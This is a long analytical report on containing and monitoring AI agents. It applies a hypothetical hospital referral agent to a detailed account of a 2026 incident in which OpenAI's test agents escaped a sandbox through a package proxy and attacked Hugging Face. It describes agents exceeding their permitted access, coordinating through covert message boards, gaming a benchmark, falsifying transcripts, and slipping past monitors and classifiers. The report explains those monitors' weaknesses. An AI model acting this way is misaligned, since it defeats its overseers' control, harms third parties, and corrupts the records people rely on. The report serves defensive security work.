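Another version of the reply is to track where data came from. Abdollahi and colleagues describe systems that label data as confidential or untrusted and carry the labels through the agent's work. Such a system can stop a permitted tool from sending out confidential data, which an ordinary list of allowed tools would not prevent. But every summary the referral agent writes depends on a letter from outside, so all of them would correctly be labeled untrusted, and the consultant couldn't use the label to tell whether a summary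 was right.

Some harm also appears only across many actions. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) warns that thousands of individually plausible actions can hide behaviour that has drifted from the task. Suppose the agent makes symptoms sound slightly less urgent whenever a letter comes from one clinic. That clinic's patients would wait longer than everyone else's, but a doctor might accept each summary on its own, and no rule that checks one summary at a time would reveal the pattern.

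Tight rules are also hard to maintain. Docker, which sells sandboxes and policy software, admits that narrow network rules break legitimate installations and that short-lived credentials expire during long tasks. Staff notice these failures immediately but don't notice excessive access until something goes wrong, so they are tempted to loosen each rule until the agent works again. Docker suggests adding more friction to actions with more serious possible consequences. In the hospital, the agent could read the current letter without approval, while a change to a medicines list could require a pharmacist's approval and a deletion could be delayed for 48 hours.

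## Detecting misbehaviour inside the boundary

Rules about permitted actions don't prevent all harm, so the hospital also has to monitor what the agent does, and isolation makes that harder. Anthropic says its desktop agent appeared to the security software on companies' computers only as "an opaque hypervisor process". Administrators can collect event logs afterwards to reconstruct an incident, but if the referral agent finishes a letter in about 90 seconds, a log collected the next morning is too late to stop it.

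Anthropic later moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine and kept only the code that the agent runs inside it, because the whole product was unusable when the machine failed to start. This change probably lets security software on the host observe more. The hospital shouldn't copy it, because the loop is the vendor's program and the boundary exists partly to contain that program, so the hospital has to monitor the agent from other places.

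### Where to observe the agent

| Observation point | What it can record | What it misses | Could the agent alter the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the virtual machine | Commands, running programs, file changes | Whatever a compromised kernel hides | Yes, if it takes over the kernel |
| Supervisor | Model calls, record requests, refused connections, the summary | Work inside the machine between requests | Only by breaking into the supervisor |
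| Hypervisor | Processor, memory and disk use, and raw memory | What the activity means | Not without escaping, but it can make its memory misleading |
| Internal services | Which record each request opened or changed | Why the agent asked | Only if its permissions there reach the logs |

A sensor inside the virtual machine gives the most detail, but it depends on a kernel the agent might control. Anthropic makes the same distinction for the six isolation mechanisms around its desktop agent: two operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive an agent with full control of the machine, while the other four depend on that kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits which found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. The hospital can still use an inside sensor if it sends each event out immediately, so that a later takeover can't erase the earlier ones.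 The supervisor should then treat it as an alert if the sensor suddenly stops sending events.

The supervisor is probably the most useful place to monitor the referral agent, because every call to the model passes through it with the text of the letter and the record. But the vendor's program assembles those calls, and a malicious program could leave things out. The record system's own log provides a check, because any read in it that the supervisor did not forward must have bypassed the supervisor.

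In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can also read the agent's memory from outside. This memory is only bytes, so software has to work out which programs and files they represent. A confidential virtual machine would prevent the hypervisor from reading it.

### Logs the agent can't rewrite

An append-only log accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Many such logs use a hash chain, in which each record contains a hash of the one before. If someone alters a record, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. But an intruder who controls the whole log can alter a record and recalculate every later hash. The logger therefore sends its latest hash regularly to a separate system that the intruder doesn't control, a step called anchoring.

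Airlock, the design that puts the supervisor in its own confidential virtual machine, keeps a log of this kind. It records the policies in force, the decision on each file request, the connections the agent's sandbox requests, and the connections and name lookups that leave the supervisor's machine. An investigator can then compare the connections that left with those the agent requested. One test run made 236,000 file requests, so the log reduces the reads and writes on each open file to one record, but keeps every creation, renaming and deletion.

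Every two seconds by default, the logger computes a single hash from the new records and sends it to Azure Confidential Ledger, Microsoft's append-only service, with as many of the records as fit in an entry. New encrypted web connections wait for the ledger because they can't be undone once made, but file requests go ahead without waiting. In the researchers' tests, the wait averaged 259 milliseconds per connection, or 3.8 seconds per task, and made up nearly all the time that logging added.

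If an intruder later takes over the supervisor's machine, the anchored history survives. The intruder might erase the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and name lookups, but not the record of a new encrypted connection. Records written after the takeover are unreliable, since the intruder then controls the program that writes them. The logger writes a heartbeat record every ten seconds when nothing else happens, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a logger that has stopped.

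The hospital couldn't copy this design as it is, because Microsoft's ledger is an outside service and its entries contain the full records, which may include file names with patients' details. The hospital could instead anchor to its own log server, with different administrators from those who run the agent. Sending the records through a data diode would stop anyone on the agent's side from reaching the old ones. But the diode would also block the log server's confirmations, so the supervisor could no longer hold a connection until it knew the connection's record was safe.

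Airlock's log also records little about content. It can show that the agent opened a patient's file, but not whether the summary left out an allergy. To investigate that, the hospital also has to keep the letter, the prompts and the summary. The log then becomes another store of confidential records and needs its own access limits.

A complete, unaltered log doesn't prove that anything was checking it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled safety classifiers on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. It also disabled the logging of flagged traffic, so nobody could find the problem later without going back to the raw transcripts. The hospital can catch a fault like this by regularly submitting an invented letter that should set off an alert.

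### Rules, anomaly detection and decoys

The referral agent's work is regular enough for some fairly simple detectors to suit it well. A rule flags a specific event, such as a request for a second patient's record or a gap in the log. Attempts to reach the internet are routine on a programmer's laptop, but each one is worth investigating in a no-egress runtime, even though the cause may be harmless, such as a program that checks for updates at startup. Rules are easy to test, but they cover only the events that someone anticipated.

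Anomaly detection compares each job with a baseline of normal ones. A typical referral might take a minute or two and ten model calls. One that takes 40 calls would stand out, whether the cause was a hostile letter or an unreadable fax. Coding agents are harder to monitor this way because their work varies so much. Even for the referral agent, a sabotaged summary may have a normal length, running time and number of calls. The hospital also has to rebuild the baseline after each model update, because the update changes what is normal. And if the agent misbehaved from the first day, the baseline includes the misbehaviour.

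Docker recommends evaluating sequences and bursts of actions across several systems. For example, the hospital could compare the average urgency of the summaries for each clinic with the urgency stated in that clinic's letters, to find an agent that understates how urgent one clinic's cases are.

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake password or key that no legitimate job uses. The hospital could leave one in a settings file inside the virtual machine and have the supervisor raise an alert if it appears in a request. False alerts should be very rare, since legitimate work never requires it. Raftari recommends letting an agent reach only synthetic secrets or honeytokens unless its job requires real ones. In Airlock, the agent already holds fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in approved requests. These could double as decoys, because a fake credential in a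 request to any other destination would be a clear sign of trouble.

A decoy token might have given early warning in the PocketOS case, where the agent searched for a token and used the one it found. It would not detect an agent that never looks for a token, such as one that only leaves an allergy out of a summary. A capable model may also recognise a decoy and not use it.

### Models that read the agent's actions

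Judging whether a command suits its purpose requires some understanding of the task, so several companies have a second model check what the agent does. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one of the better-documented examples, Anthropic's two-stage approval classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

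The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because hostile text usually enters through them.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic) |
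|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a request to tidy a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

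Auto mode did much worse in another test, by researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich. It missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The researchers built scenarios around tasks such as deleting old branches and cancelling jobs, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. More than half of the 253 actions should have been blocked, a far higher share than in ordinary use. A Claude model also did the first round of labelling, and people checked its work. The two sets of figures probably differ mostly because the tests were different, so a hospital can't use either set to predict how well auto mode would work there.

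The figures are even less relevant to referral letters. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in its project folder without consulting Anthropic's classifier, on the grounds that programmers can review such edits later. For the referral agent, the same kinds of action are opening the letter and writing the summary, which is where sabotage would happen. A monitor for the hospital would therefore have to check the reads and edits that Anthropic's classifier skips.

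An agent's written reasoning can help a monitor or mislead it. Anthropic tested its monitors on three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. One monitor, designed to review transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

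An internal research model produced the opposite result. The monitor flagged that run, but probably only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. It flagged nothing in the user's messages, tool calls or results. Leaving out the reasoning would therefore have added one detection and lost another. The hospital could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and act on an alert from either, though this would produce more false alerts.

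Auto mode's classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in these incidents and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block. Separate classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking flagged more than 40% of the turns in every incident, but Anthropic doesn't use them in security exercises because they flag so much of the intended work. The monitors it built after the incidents catch this behaviour reliably, but it designed them with these cases in mind, so their success is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure.

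Some monitors examine the model's internal activity instead of its output. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI now runs classifiers on this activity at every token and passes worrying cases to automated investigators with more computing power. A hospital that holds the weights could in principle do this too, but it would first need a good set of examples of that model misbehaving.

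Inspecting the letter before the agent reads it also helps. Anthropic points out that after hostile text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, so reviewing it later won't reveal the attack. The inspection tool in Anthropic's coding agent adds a warning to suspicious text and passes it on to the agent. The hospital can be stricter and send a suspicious letter to a clerk, who can summarise it by hand.

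### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the agent handles 100,000 letters and misbehaves seriously in ten of those sessions. The hospital's monitor catches 80% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, which sounds respectable. It produces eight true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The chance that any given alert is genuine is

$\frac{10 \times 0.8}{10 \times 0.8 + 99{,}990 \times 0.01} \approx 0.8\%$

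Catching more of the bad sessions would barely raise the share of alerts that are genuine, because there are only ten bad sessions. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alerts, and roughly one alert in 13 would be genuine.

The workload may be manageable. At 400 letters per working day, 100,000 letters take about a year, so the monitor would raise four false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, a clerk could check them in under an hour. The harder part would be reading every alert carefully, because the clerk would dismiss about 125 false alerts for every real one.

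Suppliers often give error rates per action, which look much smaller than rates per session. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions and its errors are independent, a session with 26 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer team found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, although some of those denials were presumably right. The hospital should ask for the rate per session, or measure it on its own letters.

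Anthropic had the same problem on a much larger scale when it searched for further incidents like the three above. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The four incidents involved seven runs in total, so there were more than a million flagged transcripts for each of those runs. People couldn't have read them all, and Claude may have missed some cases.

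Human reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false positives, which let some flawed training environments stay in use longer than they should have. The warnings were about those environments, not about agents working for customers. Anthropic doesn't say why the reviewers dismissed them. Alderson, a blogger who writes about agent security, argues that people stop believing a system when most of its alarms are false. That seems likely to be part of the explanation, though Anthropic also says it was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

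A second check can remove many false alerts before a person reviews them. The second stage of Anthropic's classifier cleared about 95% of the first stage's false blocks, but also about 11% of its correct ones. A second stage that performed as well on the hospital's alerts would leave about seven true alerts and 47 false ones, so roughly one in eight would be true. This second stage would have to use different evidence from the first, such as the patient's record instead of the letter.

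How an alert is presented probably matters too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may disagree with plans more often, but a plan also gives them something they can judge. The hospital could likewise show the letter, the relevant part of the record and the summary side by side in each alert. It could also mix in invented cases with known faults. If a clerk finds a planted case every week or two, they are less likely to overlook real ones, and the hospital learns how many the clerk misses.

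### What detection adds when an agent keeps trying

Detection that catches only a small share of attempts can still make a large difference if the agent needs many attempts to escape. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it.

Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt to escape succeeds. If it fails, let $d$ be the chance that the hospital notices the failure and stops the agent before it tries again. The agent escapes if the first attempt works, or if the attempt fails unnoticed and the agent escapes later. Writing $E$ for the chance that it eventually escapes:

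$E = p + (1-p)(1-d)E$

Solving for $E$ gives

$E = \frac{p}{p + d(1-p)}$

With $p = 0.001$ and $d = 0.1$, the agent has about a 1% chance of ever escaping. If nobody notices its failures, it has a 63% chance of escaping within 1,000 attempts, and will almost certainly escape if it can keep trying indefinitely. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Chance of escape per attempt | No failures noticed, 1,000 attempts | 1% noticed | 10% noticed | 50% noticed |
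|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

When $p$ is much smaller than $d$, the risk is close to $p/d$. Making the boundary ten times harder to break then helps about as much as noticing ten times as many failures, and doing both reduces the risk a hundredfold. Even perfect detection can't bring the risk below $p$, because the first attempt may succeed.

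The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that $p$ and $d$ stay the same, but neither assumption is safe. A capable agent learns from its failures, so $p$ may rise with each attempt. A monitor that misses one attempt may miss all similar ones, as happened when Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor for most of an attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitor can't detect this agent's method at all, and that otherwise it detects one failed attempt in ten. The chance of escape within 1,000 attempts is then about 7%, rather than 1%, and most of that comes from the cases in which the monitor can't detect the method. This is a good reason to combine detectors that have different weaknesses.

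The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't run again after it is stopped. If the hospital stops a suspicious job, deletes the virtual machine and carries on with the next letter, each new job has another 1% chance of escaping. After 100 jobs, the chance that at least one has escaped is back to about 63%. Someone therefore has to find out what the agent was trying to do before the hospital runs it again.

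The formula also does not apply to harm that needs only one permitted action. An agent that leaves an allergy out of a summary succeeds on its first attempt, so there are no earlier failures for the monitor to detect. The monitor has to find the omission in the summary itself, before the consultant relies on it.

### Who may stop the agent, and how fast

An alert reduces harm only if a person or program acts on it in time. Raftari suggests comparing the shortest time in which the agent could do damage with the time it takes to raise an alert, decide what to do and stop the agent. An administrator can't reliably do all that within a 90-second job, especially at night. Docker estimates that reviewing each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face for 30 seconds would take 147 hours, which is longer than the attack itself, which lasted four and a half days (about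 108 hours).

The supervisor should therefore stop individual jobs automatically. Anthropic's new monitor for evaluations does this, blocking the action before it runs, ending the task and alerting a person. Anthropic's coding agent may look for a safer approach after a denial, and the system stops it only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. This leeway suits a programmer who would lose hours of work to a false alarm. In Anthropic's limited tests, however, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar. The referral agent has few legitimate requests, so the supervisor can end a job at the first request outside its permissions and pass the letter to a clerk.

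Raftari proposes two thresholds, one that pauses the agent for review and a higher one that stops it and every related run. The hospital should set them before going live and test how often they stop good jobs. Raftari expects thresholds fixed in advance to shorten the time to containment, but this is still a hypothesis. The reason to fix them in advance is that people under pressure can talk themselves into waiting. Alderson notes that OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in June 2026 and let the run continue, and OpenAI now says that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

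When the supervisor stops a job, it should revoke the job's token, hold back the summary and have the hypervisor pause the virtual machine. Pausing preserves the memory for investigators, whereas the hospital's normal practice of deleting each machine after its letter would destroy that evidence. The agent must not be able to access the stop mechanism, which should use separate credentials and must not rely on the vendor's program to shut itself down.

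There is more time to detect a wrong summary, because the damage happens when a consultant acts on it. If the supervisor releases summaries once an hour, as it might already do to hide their timing, slower and more thorough checks can finish before each release. An urgent referral may not be able to wait, so a clinician could read the referral letter directly while the checks run.

A person still has to decide whether to stop the other jobs. The administrator on call should be able to halt every agent at once without asking the clinic's manager or the vendor, who both have reasons to keep them running. Stopping them over a false alarm would leave staff summarising letters by hand for a few hours, but the hospital needs enough staff for that anyway in case the server fails. The hospital should rehearse the whole sequence with an invented hostile letter and time it from the alert to the last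 job stopping.

Restarting the agent should require more agreement than stopping it. Raftari would require evidence that the hospital has fixed the cause, and then a supervised test of the repaired boundary. After clinicians have rechecked the summaries that the same version of the agent had already released, the record system's administrator and a senior clinician could decide together whether to restart it.

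## Containment and detection in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a network that had no direct internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Less than a week earlier, OpenAI had found the agents misusing an internal service, repaired the service and restarted the tests. OpenAI later published a dated account of the controls and alerts, which lets readers compare what the boundary stopped with what people did when it failed.

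The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. To pass, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from the target program. Most agents ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

### What the research environment permitted

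Each run had its own container with a command line, Python and other tools. Network rules outside the container blocked direct connections to the internet. Agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internet-connected package proxy made by JFrog. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own machines. Some runs could also use WebCache, a service that fetched web pages under central rules.

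Many runs shared one Artifactory password. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory also didn't hide one user's activity from another. An agent could so notice packages that other agents had fetched, although OpenAI intended the runs to be separate. The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

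### The first misuse and the June alert

Agents first wrote a file of their own to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May, during training, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach, so it tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it, and by 13 May more agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

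The agents needed no security flaw to use this message board, because the shared password already allowed them to write files. Lampson would have called it a storage channel. OpenAI's network rules controlled traffic to the outside but not messages between runs that used the same service.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them make Artifactory send requests to outside addresses, and they shared what they learned on the message board. The same day, other agents used WebCache to write to Hugging Face with access tokens that its users had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence linking those writes to the July attack. Around this time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone stopped the runs.

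On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program probes many machines for services it can connect to. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

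OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. Probing a network may have looked like normal behaviour in a hacking test, much as one of Anthropic's classifiers let through a real intrusion that resembled a security exercise. But the responders already knew that the agents were using a service in an unintended way. A rule to stop any run that left its assigned target would not have required them to decide whether the activity was dangerous.

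### The repair and the intrusion

The agents sent so much traffic that Artifactory failed late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and programs that let the agents run commands on the service. They took Artifactory offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had built a fresh copy, removed the shared password from new runs and blocked the paths the agents had used to become administrators. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but the response leaders didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

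The new copy blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after Artifactory came back online. Later that day, the agents created a new board by writing messages into folder names.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines hosting their containers. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked it. The agent instead reached the internet by exploiting other functions of Artifactory, a service it was permitted to access.

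Artifactory was an awkward way to use the internet, so the agents also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. They used it to run commands and send requests to other sites. On 10 July, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board.

The intrusion began early on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a specially made dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal its credentials. That afternoon, agents ran commands on a server. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories in total. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

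### Detection and containment at OpenAI

After 13 July, agents continued attacking OpenAI's own research systems. One group had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator passes. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found this key material in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read, and used it to gain administrator access again. Clearing each agent's container would not have prevented this, because the key material was in a service that the runs shared.

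OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 that day about unusual use of Artifactory's identities. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Just before 16:00 they took control of a host machine through a publicly known flaw in its kernel. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

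| Signal | OpenAI's response | Wait before the runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | Reports no stop | About 40 days, to the shutdown of 5 July |
| 27 June: alert about a port sweep | Investigates and lets the run continue | 8 days |
| 5 July: alert after Artifactory fails | Takes Artifactory offline, repairs it and resumes tests on 7 July | Same day, but agents are back online on 8 July |
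| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | Asks on 17 July, as a customer, whether its data is affected | 3 days |
| 19 July: alert about Artifactory identities | Investigates, then stops the tests | 5.5 hours |

OpenAI describes no alert that led it to act in the 11 days after the agents regained internet access. It also didn't recognise its own agents in Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's responders discovered the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion into its systems.

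On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It initially denied all outbound traffic from these research workloads, required microVMs for them, and later removed Artifactory from the environment. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. An overlooked version of a related model kept running until 29 July.

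### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system in which a language model separates likely attacks from routine noise in security records. The system flagged the intrusion by correlating several records, none of which identified it alone. Hugging Face cut off the agents about two and a half days after the first server exposed its credentials. This was too late to protect the credentials and private code, but OpenAI took much longer to detect the same agents.

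The two companies had different information. Hugging Face was watching production servers that should never have run an outsider's commands, whereas OpenAI had asked its agents to attack software. The intrusion also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that responders were reached more slowly before, although the company gives no times.

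Hugging Face's investigators then tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. The hospital would face the same problem. The investigators switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in those records inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. It hosts open-weight models and benefits when people use them, but the advice suits any organisation that can't send its logs to a vendor.

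Reconstructing the attack took some time. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the campaign lasted, what the datasets were and who ran the program on Modal. The damage to customers seems to have been limited. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests.

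### The METR and Redwood assessment

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. OpenAI says no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. The agents soon learned to calculate the flags without attacking the targets. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that a second check of their transcripts would reject any flag obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this check worked. OpenAI's version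 of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task. Some agents refused to take part. Others hesitated until another agent posted permission on the board, which they treated as authorisation. A monitor with access to this reasoning would have found many passages to flag.

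The agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls in which the agent had replaced the real command or its output. The cases they found were small tests, and the agents had to take visible steps to prepare them. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors received, but the two statements may refer to different logs or different attempts. Either way, an agent's transcript needs to be checked against logs the agent cannot access.

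The assessment is strong evidence about the agents' behaviour but provides little about OpenAI's controls, because METR and OpenAI agreed to exclude the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the breach and OpenAI's response. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they acknowledge that it may have described the agents too charitably.

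They also found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. They don't know why. OpenAI's published account mentions no deliberate stop at that time, so neither company's detection explains why the attack weakened so much.

### OpenAI's lessons and plan

OpenAI concludes that no single control should be treated as fully reliable, and that prevention, detection and response each need several controls that can fail independently. Its plan covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response.

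To contain high-risk runs, OpenAI no longer allows them to reach the internet, directly or through another service, though in certain cases they can use a cache of web content. Their code must run in virtual machines. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster each have their own network rules, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing those rules. It also plans to have its own models attack the environment regularly, since a later change can reopen a path that engineers have closed.

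Monitoring now includes the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already monitored much of its training this way, but not these tests. It says OpenAI's current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing. But OpenAI had used examples from the incident to make the system better at finding this behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

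An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it, but 30 minutes is still a long time for agents as fast as these. OpenAI is also building tools to stop runs automatically if nobody responds, and says it will define who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it.

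The training changes are meant to make agents less likely to test the boundary. OpenAI will reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and will train them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. During the earlier training runs, some agents received rewards after getting round restrictions, and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common. The research model also trained while the first message board and the internet route were open, so a leak in a training environment may have taught it to look for similar leaks later.

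### How far the case applies elsewhere

The agents were OpenAI's own and ran without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full ability. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Both results come from the company that sells these safeguards, and neither shows how they would perform against an agent already following hostile instructions.

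The scale was also unusual, as OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and some ran for days. A hospital agent that has 90 seconds to handle one letter and no contact with other jobs has far fewer opportunities to find a flaw or pass it on.

Most importantly for a no-egress design, the network had a permitted service with an internet connection. The incident therefore provides direct evidence about the common arrangement of a closed network with a package proxy, but it can't show how these agents would have fared without such a service. GPT-5.6 Sol agents running with reduced safeguards also reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face's servers, so the danger isn't confined to an experimental model.

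### The dispute over what failed

One explanation is that OpenAI's sandbox was never properly closed. GitLab's warning about package proxies supports this explanation. GitLab sells a development platform with its own package registry, so it has an interest in how companies secure such services.

The timeline supports this explanation quite well. The outbound controls blocked the direct connection on 9 July, and every route to the internet that OpenAI describes for July began with Artifactory. An offline mirror of approved packages would have removed that route. It might not have contained the agents indefinitely, because they had also taken control of the virtual machines around their containers and, with more time, might have found another service to exploit. It also would not have stopped the message board if agents could write to the mirror. Still, without a connected service to misuse,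 an agent would have had to defeat the outbound controls directly, and the published record does not show any agent doing that.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' ability. The agents found several previously unknown flaws and got past the repaired Artifactory in less than two days. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that JFrog's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Unlike the agents in Anthropic's tests, which had a live internet connection by mistake, these agents had to exploit flaws to get out. This is strong evidence that capable agents can defeat an ordinary sandbox.

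The models' ability does not show that the outcome was hard to avoid. The first message board relied on a shared password and required no special skill, and the kernel flaw of 19 July was already public. An account centred on the models' ability also makes OpenAI's mistakes look more excusable and its products more impressive. OpenAI's recommendation that other organisations use AI to test their defences would expand the market for those products. The advice may be right, but reviewing what Artifactory could reach would have identified the basic weakness without an advanced model.

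Other critics focus on the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signals and failed to act on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points to the sighting in late May and the June alert. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is harsher in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* He calls the July repair a "band-aid" and criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the service without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

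These critics have less commercial interest than the companies do, but they rely largely on OpenAI's own account. The kernel flaw matters less to the Hugging Face attack than Green's summary might suggest. According to OpenAI, agents used the flaw against OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to tests started after 7 July and used a different flaw in Artifactory. Responders would also have had to find out why the agents were using Artifactory and remove the route before restarting. They had another chance on 5 July, when they knew that agents had taken over the service. OpenAI cut Artifactory off from the tests on 20 July. Doing so on 5 July would have closed the path that the agents used three days later.

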